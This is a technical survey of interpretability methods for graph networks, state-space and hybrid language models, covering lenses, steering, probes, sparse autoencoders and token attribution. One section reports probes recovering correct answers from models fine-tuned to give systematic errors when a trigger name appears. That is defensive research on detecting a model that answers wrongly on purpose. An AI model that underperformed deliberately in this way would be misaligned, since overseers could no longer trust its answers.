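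Attempts to rerun these methods have gone less well. Wang and Shen couldn't reproduce XGNN's results on the cycle dataset, and on two of their own datasets XGNN gave no acceptable explanations despite extensive tuning. *GIN-Graph* (2025) reports a similar problem with Wang and Shen's GNNInterpreter, which produced no valid graph for two of the three classes in a dataset of coloured cycles, although Wang and Shen had reported an average class probability of 1.000 for both. Both reruns came from teams proposing a competing method, and the newer team may have trained a somewhat different classifier or applied a stricter test of validity. Still, the results seem to depend heavily on tuning.

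Class probability is also a poor measure of success, because these methods maximize it. A high value shows that the search worked, but the graph may still not be typical of what the classifier responds to. *XInsight* (2023) adds that XGNN returns only the highest-scoring graph, which can't reveal the full range of patterns behind a prediction. GNNInterpreter can sample many graphs, but all from one set of learned probabilities, so they may be variations on a single pattern.

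### Text: examples instead of synthesis

A language model converts each token into a vector, and gradient ascent can adjust that vector. But the result usually lies between the vectors of real tokens, and the nearest real token may have a very different effect. Searching over tokens directly takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, and even trying every way of changing one token in a given sequence takes 500,000 runs of the model. One could in principle relax tokens to probabilities, as GNNInterpreter does with edges, but the model would then process mixtures of words that it never saw in training.

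Researchers therefore often run the model on a large collection of text instead and read the passages that activate a unit most strongly. They also use such passages to automatically label experts in mixture-of-experts models. This method needs no prior, and every example is real text.

The strongest examples can still be misleading about a unit. Suppose a unit activates at 10 on legal Latin and 6 on French, and the collection contains 100 passages of legal Latin and 10,000 of French. The top 20 passages will all be legal Latin, although 99% of the passages that activate the unit are French. Nguyen and colleagues describe this problem for images, where the nine strongest examples may show only one of several things a unit detects. Sampling passages from the whole range of activations would reveal the French, but no sampling method can find an input that isn't in the collection.

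Real examples also don't separate things that usually occur together. Nguyen and colleagues generated images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches but no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network still mentioned one. The strongest real examples would probably have contained both, which would have hidden the mistake. For text, the closest equivalent is to edit the top-activating passages one word at a time and measure how the activation changes.

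## Lenses, steering and probes in state-space models

Lenses, steering and linear probes all work on state-space language models with almost no changes, but they normally use only the residual stream, not the recurrent state. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find many of the same features in small state-space models and small transformers, but this doesn't mean the models compute in the same way.

### Why the tools should transfer

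In Mamba and in RWKV, another recurrent language model, each layer adds its output to the residual stream, as in a transformer:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

$F_\ell$ contains attention and a feed-forward network in a transformer, and a short convolution and the recurrence in Mamba. A probe classifies $h_\ell$, steering adds a vector to it, and a lens turns it into a prediction of the next token. None of these tools uses anything inside $F_\ell$. Lenses rely on each layer normalizing its input rather than the sum, but Mamba, RWKV and nearly all recent transformers do this.

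Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested all three tools in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* Their closest comparison was between a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion. Both were trained on the same text, so differences between them are less likely to come from the training data.

### Steering

The steering method, contrastive activation addition, starts from two-choice questions about a behaviour. One question asks whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. The researchers run the model once with each answer, record the activations at the answer letter, and subtract the averages:

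$$v_\ell = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{behaviour}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{opposite}].$$

They then add a multiple of $v_\ell$, usually between −3 and 3, to the residual stream on new questions. Across seven behaviours, this changed the probability of the behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It hardly changed sycophancy in either model. In a larger RWKV model, steering had a smaller effect than in Llama 2, a transformer of similar size, but the effect was more consistent from layer to layer.

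These figures come from whichever layer had the strongest effect, which makes steering look more powerful in every model, especially one whose layers respond erratically. The two maximums also come from different behaviours. The results show that steering works in Mamba, but not that Mamba is harder to steer.

Paulo and colleagues also computed the same difference for the recurrent state $s_\ell$ and added it to that state. This changed behaviour, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because the two edits partly duplicate each other. Since $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, changing the residual stream changes the layer's input $x_t$ and therefore the state.

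An edit to the state also lasts, so it doesn't have to be repeated at every token as in ordinary steering. Adding a vector to RWKV's state once, at the last token before the reply, made the model tell a story in French about a dog.

A different method amplifies activations inside the recurrent layer without targeting a particular behaviour. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5 and report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, they selected 668 of 768 candidates, so the gain might come from amplifying the layer as a whole. Comparing the results with those from random selections of the same size would help rule this out.

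### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens* skips the remaining layers and decodes the current vector as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The *tuned lens* first applies a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

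Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final prediction. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the logit lens at every layer. The tuned lens's perplexity also fell steadily with depth.

The main difference was in Mamba's early layers, where both lenses did worse. Mamba has *tied embeddings*, meaning it uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and to score the output. Token $u$ enters the model as the vector $e_u$, and the logit lens at the start gives token $v$ a score of roughly $e_u \cdot e_v$. This score is usually highest when $v = u$, so the lens repeats the current token instead of predicting the next one. RWKV is also recurrent but has separate matrices, and its early-layer perplexity with the logit lens was much lower. This suggests that the tied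 embeddings are the cause, not the recurrence, and that a transformer with tied embeddings should show the same effect.

### Probes for answers the model withholds

For the probing test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answer to hard questions with "Bob".

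In Mamba, every probing method trained this way had an average AUROC above 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. The best method used the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, and scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. A separate detector, meant to flag when the model was in its "Bob" mode, did slightly worse in Mamba than in BTLM. With logistic regression probes, it scored 0.79 in Mamba and 0.84 in BTLM.

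The probes' performance varied widely between tasks. In Mamba, logistic regression scored 0.97 on the sentiment of a text but only 0.46 on modular addition and 0.50 on squaring. On modular addition, Mamba itself scored 0.59 on hard questions with "Alice", so there may have been little correct information to recover. On squaring, Mamba scored 0.77, so it could often find the answer, but the probe didn't recover it from the layer the researchers used.

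### Reading the recurrent state

A concept can disappear from the residual stream and still affect the output later, because the recurrent state carries it forward. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, therefore built a lens for the state of Mamba and its successors, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3. Their *Jacobian lens* uses the average derivative of the final layer's output with respect to an earlier activation:

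$$J^{h}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad J^{s}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial Z}{\partial s_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of the final residual vectors at the current and later tokens. Multiplying an activation by its matrix converts it into the form of a final vector, which the lens decodes as usual. This puts the state and the residual stream in the same coordinates, so their readouts can be added.

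Answering each test prompt requires a concept that the prompt never names. For example, to say which country lies north of the state containing the Space Needle, a model might first identify Seattle. The scores below are for Mamba-2 and run from 0 to 1. They are higher when the unnamed concept ranks near the top of the lens's predictions in at least one layer.

| Task | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian, residual stream | Jacobian, state | Jacobian, both |
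|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasoning steps | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Arithmetic | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

The state readout beat all three residual-stream lenses on every task. The gap depends partly on the lens, since on arithmetic the tuned lens recovered much more from the residual stream than the Jacobian lens did. The state's larger size doesn't explain the result, because scrambling its coordinates before decoding cut the first score from 0.557 to 0.021.

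In the Space Needle prompt, the state lens at one layer ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, which an ordinary lens reads, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every layer over the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared in the residual stream and never reached the state lens's top 100, so neither readout is enough alone.

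### Naming a concept and using it

Wang and Reid also used the lens to replace one concept with another. If $a$ and $b$ are the unit directions for the old and new concepts, their edit is

$$x' = x + |x^{\top}a|\,(b - a).$$

The absolute value ensures that the edit always pushes from $a$ towards $b$. An earlier method swaps the amounts of the two concepts, which pushes the wrong way if the activation already contains more of the new one. The new concept entered Mamba-2's top five predictions in 114 of 335 trials with the earlier method and in 333 with the new edit, or 258 when the researchers edited only the state. The edits differ in size, so some of the improvement may come from pushing harder.

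Getting the model to use the new concept was much harder. After an edit from Einstein to Newton, for example, the model should answer "Isaac" when asked for the person's first name, but the edited models often answered such questions with the new concept itself ("Newton"). On Mamba-3, editing the state alone gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, while editing the state and the residual stream together never did. With a different edit, the combination was slightly better than the state alone (14 against 12). So the small benefit Paulo and colleagues found from combining the two depends on the kind of edit.

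### Matching features across architectures

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes whether methods transfer across architectures from whether conclusions do. A probe may work on Mamba even if Mamba represents language quite differently from a transformer. SAEs allow a more direct comparison of the two models' representations.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. Both models have activation vectors of length 768, and every SAE had 24,576 entries, 32 times as many. The researchers ran a million tokens through both models and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature $i$, they found the Mamba feature $j$ with the most similar responses:

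$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

Two further comparisons show how high this number could reasonably be:

| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Even two sets of SAEs trained on the same model don't match perfectly, and changing the architecture lowers the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed does. But individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models. Repeating the comparison with RWKV instead of Mamba gave slightly lower correlations but supported the same conclusion.

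The true gap may be a little larger than 0.02. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia, which tends to raise the maximum.

More than 30% of Pythia features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, but the features with near-perfect matches mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text, so both would probably need such features. More abstract features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the lower correlations are not specific to Mamba.

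### Dictionaries of different sizes

In September 2026, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues reported even stronger agreement, on much weaker evidence, in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They compared a middle layer of Mamba-130M with a middle layer of Pythia-70M on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. They scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. They concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a Pythia feature.

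"Strongly" here means a score above 0.35, a threshold Nagaraj and colleagues chose after seeing the results. The highest score for any pair was 0.41, so even the best-matched features were active together on fewer than half of the tokens that activated either one. Some overlap also happens by chance. A Pythia feature active on every token would score 0.4 against any Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens, whatever the two represented. Nagaraj and colleagues leave a comparison with random pairs to future work, and without one a score of 0.35 is hard to interpret.

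The dictionaries also differ in size. The Pythia SAE has 32,768 entries, 64 times the dimension of its activation vector, while the Mamba SAE has 12,288, only 16 times the dimension. If many Mamba features had no counterpart even in the larger dictionary, that would be good evidence of a real difference. Finding a counterpart for nearly all of them is less informative, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a match.

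The mismatch also undermines a second finding, that Mamba's features mix unrelated things more than Pythia's do. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish text, while its closest Pythia counterpart responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine features. A small dictionary could cause the same mixing, since it has fewer entries to cover everything it must represent. They acknowledge this and present their explanation as a hypothesis. The obvious next test is to train SAEs with the same expansion factor on both models.

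### Similar features, different computation

Matched SAE features show that two models respond to the same things, but not that they compute or use those features in the same way. Similarly, two programs can both have a variable that is 1 when a number is even, although one checks the last digit and the other divides by two. Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence and found much the same algorithm as in transformers, except that Mamba stores some information one token later.

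Transformers with different kinds of attention can have similar activations in some layers yet respond differently to the same kind of intervention. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an activation similarity of 0.875 (on a scale where 1 is identical) in the layers before the models reached an answer, but only 0.274 in the layers after. Intervening on the most influential attention head changed between 43% and 63% of answers in models with standard attention, but 20% in models whose heads share some of their weights. Researchers could test Mamba and Pythia more directly by suppressing a matched feature in each and comparing how the predictions change.

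### Hybrid models at larger scale

The 2024 tests used models with at most about seven billion parameters. Steering and probing have since worked on a hybrid model five times as large, but nobody appears to have repeated the "Alice" and "Bob" test or the tuned-lens measurements on a hybrid of that size.

Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3.5, a family of models with three recurrent layers for each attention layer. These recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, resemble state-space layers but write to the state only the difference between the new value and what the state already predicts. The recurrent layers are essential to the model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), removing them multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplies it by about 82, although there are three times as many recurrent layers.

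The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of four hybrid Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters. The same training procedure worked for these hybrids and for the older Qwen3 transformers, and almost none of the SAEs had a significant number of features that never activate. Both steering demonstrations use Qwen3, so they don't test steering on the hybrids.

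Yap (2026) steered the largest of these hybrids in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap trained a linear probe on SAE coefficients to detect a trait, such as autonomy, and converted its weights $w$ into a steering vector, $v = W_{\text{dec}}\,w$. In 50 scenarios, the model could search the web, run code or ask the user for help. Adding twice the autonomy vector cut requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At five times the vector, the model stopped using tools. Yap didn't test the simpler difference-of-averages method from 2024, so we can't tell from the size of the effect whether large hybrids are easier to steer.

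A probe that predicts a trait accurately may not provide a vector that controls it. A probe for willingness to take risks explained 79.5% of the variance in its labels, and a probe for eagerness to use tools explained 79.2% at the same layer. Steering with the tool-use vector increased tool calls, but steering with the risk vector only suppressed activity. The risk probe had found a pattern that predicts the trait but doesn't seem to cause it.

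Steering reduced requests for help when applied only while the model read the prompt, but had no detectable effect when applied only while it generated its reply. Yap concludes that the model decides how to act while reading and that the recurrent state carries the decision forward. That is plausible, but ten of the model's 40 layers use attention, which also stores information about the prompt and could carry the decision instead. Yap also did not test a transformer for comparison. Steering during generation may still matter when combined with steering during the prompt, since steering throughout produced 2.10 other tool calls per scenario, compared with 1.16 for steering only during the prompt.

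The other large hybrid with results is the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When Wang and Reid inserted a concept into its recurrent state and asked the model to name it, the correct word was the top prediction in 93 of 99 trials. Inserting concepts into the residual stream never worked. Results for pure state-space models ranged from 0 of 99 for the original Mamba to 49 of 101 for Mamba-3, so inserting concepts into the state does not work on all recurrent models. On Nemotron's residual stream, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on only one of the six tasks, compared with all six in Pythia. A lens that works well on a transformer can therefore be a poor choice for a hybrid, even if it runs without modification.

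## Token attribution and the recurrent state in state-space models

A lens on the recurrent state can show that a model has "Seattle" in memory, but not which earlier tokens put it there. To find those tokens in a transformer, researchers often start with the attention matrix. A state-space layer has no attention matrix, but its recurrence implies a weight from each earlier token to each later one. Maps built from these weights work fairly well once they cover the whole layer. But the weights are a poor guide for interventions because the layer mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state.

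### Unrolling the recurrence

The recurrence is $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$, with output $y_t = C_t s_t$. If the state starts empty, substituting each state into the next gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\,(A_i A_{i-1}\cdots A_{j+1})\,B_j.$$

The factors of $\alpha_{ij}$ apply from right to left. $B_j$ writes token $j$ into the state, each $A$ carries it past one more token, and $C_i$ reads it out. If the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are 1, and every $A$ is 0.5, the third output is $0.25x_1 + 0.5x_2 + x_3$. If $A_2$ is zero instead, the layer erases $x_1$ when the second token arrives, and the third output is $0.5x_2 + x_3$.

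In Mamba the decay is always between 0 and 1, so it can approach 0 but never reach it. The layer computes a step size from each token, and a larger step size both shrinks the old state and strengthens the new token's contribution. A token that makes the layer forget earlier ones therefore tends to contribute strongly to the new state.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these weights for Mamba and treated them as attention. Unlike a transformer's attention weights, they can be negative and needn't sum to 1, because Mamba has no softmax. There are also far more of them, since every channel has its own matrix. A tiny vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, while a transformer of similar size has 3 attention heads. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get one map, which lets positive and negative weights cancel.

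### When the gates depend on the input

The formula gives the exact output for one input, but it doesn't show how the output would change if that input changed. In Mamba, $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ all depend on the current token, so deleting a token also changes how the layer processes the others.

Suppose the decay at the second token is $1 - x_2$ and everything else is as before. The third output is

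$$y_3 = 0.5\,\big[(1-x_2)\,x_1 + x_2\big] + x_3.$$

With $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_3 = 0$, the output is 1.25. The implied weights are 0.25 for the first token and 0.5 for the second, so the tokens contribute 1 and 0.25. But setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output to 2, because the layer no longer forgets half of $x_1$. The second token's score is therefore $+0.25$ by the implied weights but $-0.75$ by deletion.

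Attention maps have a similar problem, since deleting a token from a transformer's input changes the attention weights on the remaining tokens. The problem may be worse in Mamba because one gate can shrink every earlier token's contribution to the recurrent state at once.

### Including the rest of the layer

The implied weights cover only the recurrence. A Mamba layer also applies a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, and the SiLU activation function before the recurrence. After the recurrence, the layer multiplies the result by a gate computed from the current token.

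Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, fold all of these steps into one matrix. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, they treat the sigmoid as a fixed multiplier. The layer becomes

$$y = G\,\alpha\,Z\,M\,x,$$

where $M$ is the convolution, $Z$ holds the sigmoids, $\alpha$ holds the implied weights and $G$ is the gate. The same approach works for RWKV and for Griffin, another recurrent language model.

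Both teams tested their maps on image classifiers. They blacked out the image patches in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. They also checked how well each map separated the object from the background. "With gradients" means the method also uses the gradient for the predicted class.

| Map | Most relevant patches removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correctly separated |
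|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, recurrence only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 67.6% |
| Mamba, whole layer | 13.3 | 47.7 | 67.7% |
| Transformer attention | 20.7 | 40.8 | 59.7% |
| Mamba, recurrence only, with gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7% |
| Mamba, whole layer, with gradients | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6% |
| Transformer attention, with gradients | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3% |

The Mamba rows are directly comparable because they use the same model, and the whole-layer maps are better on every measure. Comparisons with the transformer are less reliable because, as Ali and colleagues caution, Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy whichever patches were removed.

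Leaving the convolution out of the whole-layer maps had the largest effect, cutting the average overlap between the highlighted region and the object from 62.5% to 50.6%. The recurrence alone reached 53.2%, so adding the gate and the activation without the convolution makes the maps worse. Leaving out the activation made almost no difference.

The improvement was smaller on language. On a set of science questions, maps of the whole layer did about 2% better than maps of the recurrence alone on one deletion-style test and 10% to 13% better on another.

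### MambaLRP and the conservation of relevance

When layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward, its main requirement is *conservation*, which means that the scores at every layer should add up to the same total. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, start from input-times-gradient, the simplest version of LRP, and show that three operations in Mamba break this rule:

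- SiLU: the gradient includes a term for the change in the sigmoid, which adds to or subtracts from the total.
- The recurrence: $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so the gradient includes terms for how they would change.
- The gate: multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input doubles the total. If $y = 2x \cdot 3x = 6x^2$, then input-times-gradient is $12x^2$.

To fix this, they treat the sigmoid in SiLU and $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ in the recurrence as constants during the backward pass. For the gate, they split the product into two halves and treat one half as constant, which removes the doubling. The method is then ordinary input-times-gradient, with special rules for normalization and convolution, and needs only one forward and one backward pass.

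In the toy example, ordinary input-times-gradient gives 1 to the first token and $-0.75$ to the second, which add up to 0.25 instead of the output of 1.25. With the decay held constant, the scores are 1 and 0.25, which add up correctly. But these are the same as the contributions from the implied weights, so the second token again appears to support an output that it lowers. Conservation doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method that gave the whole output to the first token would also conserve the total.

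On trained models, however, the modified rules are much better at predicting the effects of deleting inputs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the area under the output curve as they deleted inputs from least to most relevant, then subtracted the area for the reverse order. Higher differences are better, and random relevance scores give about zero. The first two columns are for a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, and the third is for a small vision Mamba.

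| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | −0.04 | −1.43 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| Implied weights, recurrence only, with gradients | 0.34 | 5.33 | 2.68 |
| LRP without the Mamba rules | 0.82 | 5.31 | 2.55 |
| MambaLRP | 1.16 | 7.08 | 4.72 |

Input-times-gradient was nearly the best method for edges in trained graph networks, but it is no better than random in state-space models. The recurrence is the main cause. Leaving out only the rule that holds $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ constant lowered the score on photographs from 4.72 to 0.14. Leaving out the gate rule lowered it to 4.02, and leaving out the SiLU rule lowered it to 4.62.

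A likely reason is that the layer multiplies many decays together over a long input. The gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to each decay, which may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole word or patch. *HiLRP* and *DAVE* found something similar in vision transformers, where ignoring changes in the attention weights made the maps steadier.

The method also found long-range dependencies. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a small Mamba model continue 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens. The most relevant tokens were mostly recent, but some were spread throughout the document. For example, when the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, earlier dates in the text received high scores.

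### Splitting a layer's output by token

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, keep more detail by computing a vector for each pair of tokens instead of averaging the channels into a single weight. The vector $T_i(x_j)$ is the part of the layer's output at token $i$ that comes from token $j$, and its length is the attribution score.

SiLU complicates token attribution because it comes after the convolution has mixed several tokens, and SiLU of a sum isn't the sum of the SiLUs. For example, $\mathrm{SiLU}(2)$ is 1.76, but $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) + \mathrm{SiLU}(1)$ is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's share separately and accept the error, which grows in deeper layers. They also removed the activation from a Mamba-2 model and trained it further, which eliminated the error and barely changed the quality of the translations or explanations. Zimerman and colleagues avoid the error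 without retraining by freezing the sigmoid, but this ignores how each token affects the sigmoid.

The first test used small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens. A correct map should link each copied token to its source or a token next to the source. The second test compared the maps with human judgments of which German and English words correspond in a translation.

| Method | Copying, Mamba (AUROC) | Copying, Mamba-2 (AUROC) | Translation, Mamba (error rate) |
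|---|---|---|---|
| Implied weights, recurrence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | – | 0.47 |
| LaTIM, one layer | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| LaTIM, all layers combined | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

LaTIM does best when applied to one layer, but the comparison favours it in two ways. Pitorro and Treviso didn't test the whole-layer weights, which include the convolution, so the first row is a weak baseline. In the translation test, the single-layer methods also use whichever layer worked best, while MambaLRP covers the whole model. Among the methods that cover all layers, MambaLRP is clearly better on translation.

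MambaLRP's score of 0.40 on copying is worse than guessing, which is surprising given its results on deletion. It may be assigning relevance to the most recently copied tokens, which the model could need to keep its place in the string, while the reference map counts only the source tokens. But this can't be the full explanation, because the combined version of LaTIM also covers the whole model and scored 0.85.

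Pitorro and Treviso also used LaTIM to examine memory failures. When a text paired several keys with numbers, a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters sometimes gave the wrong number, and the map showed it failing to focus on the right key. In another task, the model had to find the most frequent words in a passage, and the scores for repeated words faded over time. These diagnoses are plausible, but neither task has a reference map to check them against.

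### Locating and editing facts

Attribution maps suggest which tokens matter, and patching can test that directly. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared a Mamba and a Pythia transformer, each with 2.8 billion parameters. They ran Mamba on "Michael Jordan professionally played", which it completes with "basketball", and again with Pelé as the subject. They then copied single activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned:

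$$\mathrm{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}.$$

Across 400 facts, residual-stream patches had strong effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers.

The components inside Mamba's and Pythia's layers match less closely. The output of Mamba's recurrence had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like attention in a transformer. Pythia's feed-forward layers mattered mainly at the subject, but no part of a Mamba layer had an equally strong and specific role there.

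The next step was to change facts by editing the weights. ROME, a method developed for transformers, treats a weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table that turns a key vector into a value vector. To make the model say that Emmanuel Macron is the president of England, it takes the key $k$ at the end of Macron's name and searches for a value $v$ that produces the new answer. It then adds a *rank-one* matrix $\Delta$, which is a column vector times a row vector, so that

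$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v.$$

A successful edit also has to work when the prompt is reworded and leave similar facts alone. Sharma and colleagues tried 2,000 edits at each layer on each of three matrices. Edits to all three worked across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the matrix that produces the layer's output worked best. The gate's matrix had looked like the best target from patching, because the gate's effect was mostly at the subject. But edits to it failed abruptly in some middle layers, so patching wasn't a reliable guide to where an edit would work.

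### Why the implied weights are hard to cut

In a transformer, setting one attention weight to zero stops that head from moving information from an earlier token $k$ to a later token $q$. The natural equivalent in Mamba is to subtract token $k$'s implied contribution, $\alpha_{qk}$ times the input to the recurrence at $k$, from the output at $q$. Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that the model could often still use information from token $k$.

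The convolution causes this by copying part of token $k$ into the recurrence's inputs at the next three tokens. These copies reach token $q$ with their own weights. Subtracting the whole-layer contribution would remove the copies too, but some of token $k$'s influence would remain because the model computed the sigmoids and decays at those three tokens with token $k$ present.

Sharma and colleagues used a coarser intervention, replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which hides that token from all later ones. On 700 facts, hiding the tokens outside the subject in early and middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half. Hiding the subject had the largest effect in the earliest layers and again in layers 43 to 48, where the model seems to pass the answer to the end of the prompt. The method can't show which later token depends on the hidden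 information, because all of them lose it.

### A circuit for names

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traces in more detail how information moves through a smaller Mamba, with 370 million parameters, when it has to supply a missing name. In one prompt, the friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the text stops just before naming the person Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to. The answer is Lucas. The model completes about 96% of such prompts correctly.

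They first asked which layers have to move information between tokens. They replaced every layer's convolution activations with those from a prompt with different names, so that no layer could pass on anything useful about the real names. Then they restored the layers one by one, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39, out of 48, were in every resulting set, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 was in only 18% of the sets, although removing the whole layer ruins the model's performance, so it probably processes each token separately.

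In layer 39, the convolution shifts each name forward by one position before the recurrence stores it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso established this by patching the convolution's four inputs separately. At the token after a name, only the patch for the previous token mattered. They don't know why the model shifts the names.

If the recurrence stores "Isaac" when it reaches the following comma, a map built from the recurrence alone will assign the contribution of "Isaac" to the comma. This is probably one reason the convolution made such a difference to Zimerman and colleagues' maps.

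Adding and subtracting average activations at the input to layer 39's recurrence made the model replace one name with another. The representation of a name therefore seems roughly linear, although it differs between the first and second sentences. Patching the layer's state and its outputs indicated that the layer passes its answer on only at the last token.

### Patching a state that mixes every token

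Patching a recurrent state replaces information about all past tokens at once, because the state stores that information in the same set of numbers. In a transformer's attention layer, by contrast, a researcher can replace the entry for one past token and leave the others unchanged.

With a decay of 0.5, the inputs $(4, 1)$ leave a state of $0.5 \times 4 + 1 = 3$, and the inputs $(0, 3)$ also leave a state of 3. Swapping the states between runs therefore changes nothing, even though both tokens contributed differently. Real states have thousands of numbers, so an exact tie is unlikely, but the difference between two states still combines the effects of every token that differs. The result is easier to interpret when the prompts differ in a single name, but that name may also have changed what later tokens added to the state.

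Timing also affects the result. A layer's gates depend on the layers below it, so patching its state doesn't change its own later gates. The patched-in difference simply shrinks at each token:

$$\Delta s_t = A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{t_0+1}\,\Delta s_{t_0}.$$

A patch applied just after a name may fade by the end of the prompt, while the same patch at the last token could have a large effect. A weak effect may also mean that another layer's state still holds the original name.

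A researcher can avoid some of this mixing by changing what a single token adds to the state and leaving the rest alone.

### Dictionary entries shaped like memory writes

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be trained on a recurrent model's internal states, but a feature that predicts a label may not reflect anything the model learned. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained SAEs on the hidden states of a Mamba that processes stock-market data. The features identified rising, falling and flat markets perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. But the inputs included the quantities that defined these labels, and the model had also been trained to predict the labels. Without those inputs and that training objective, the score fell to 0.398, close to the 0.364 for an untrained Mamba.

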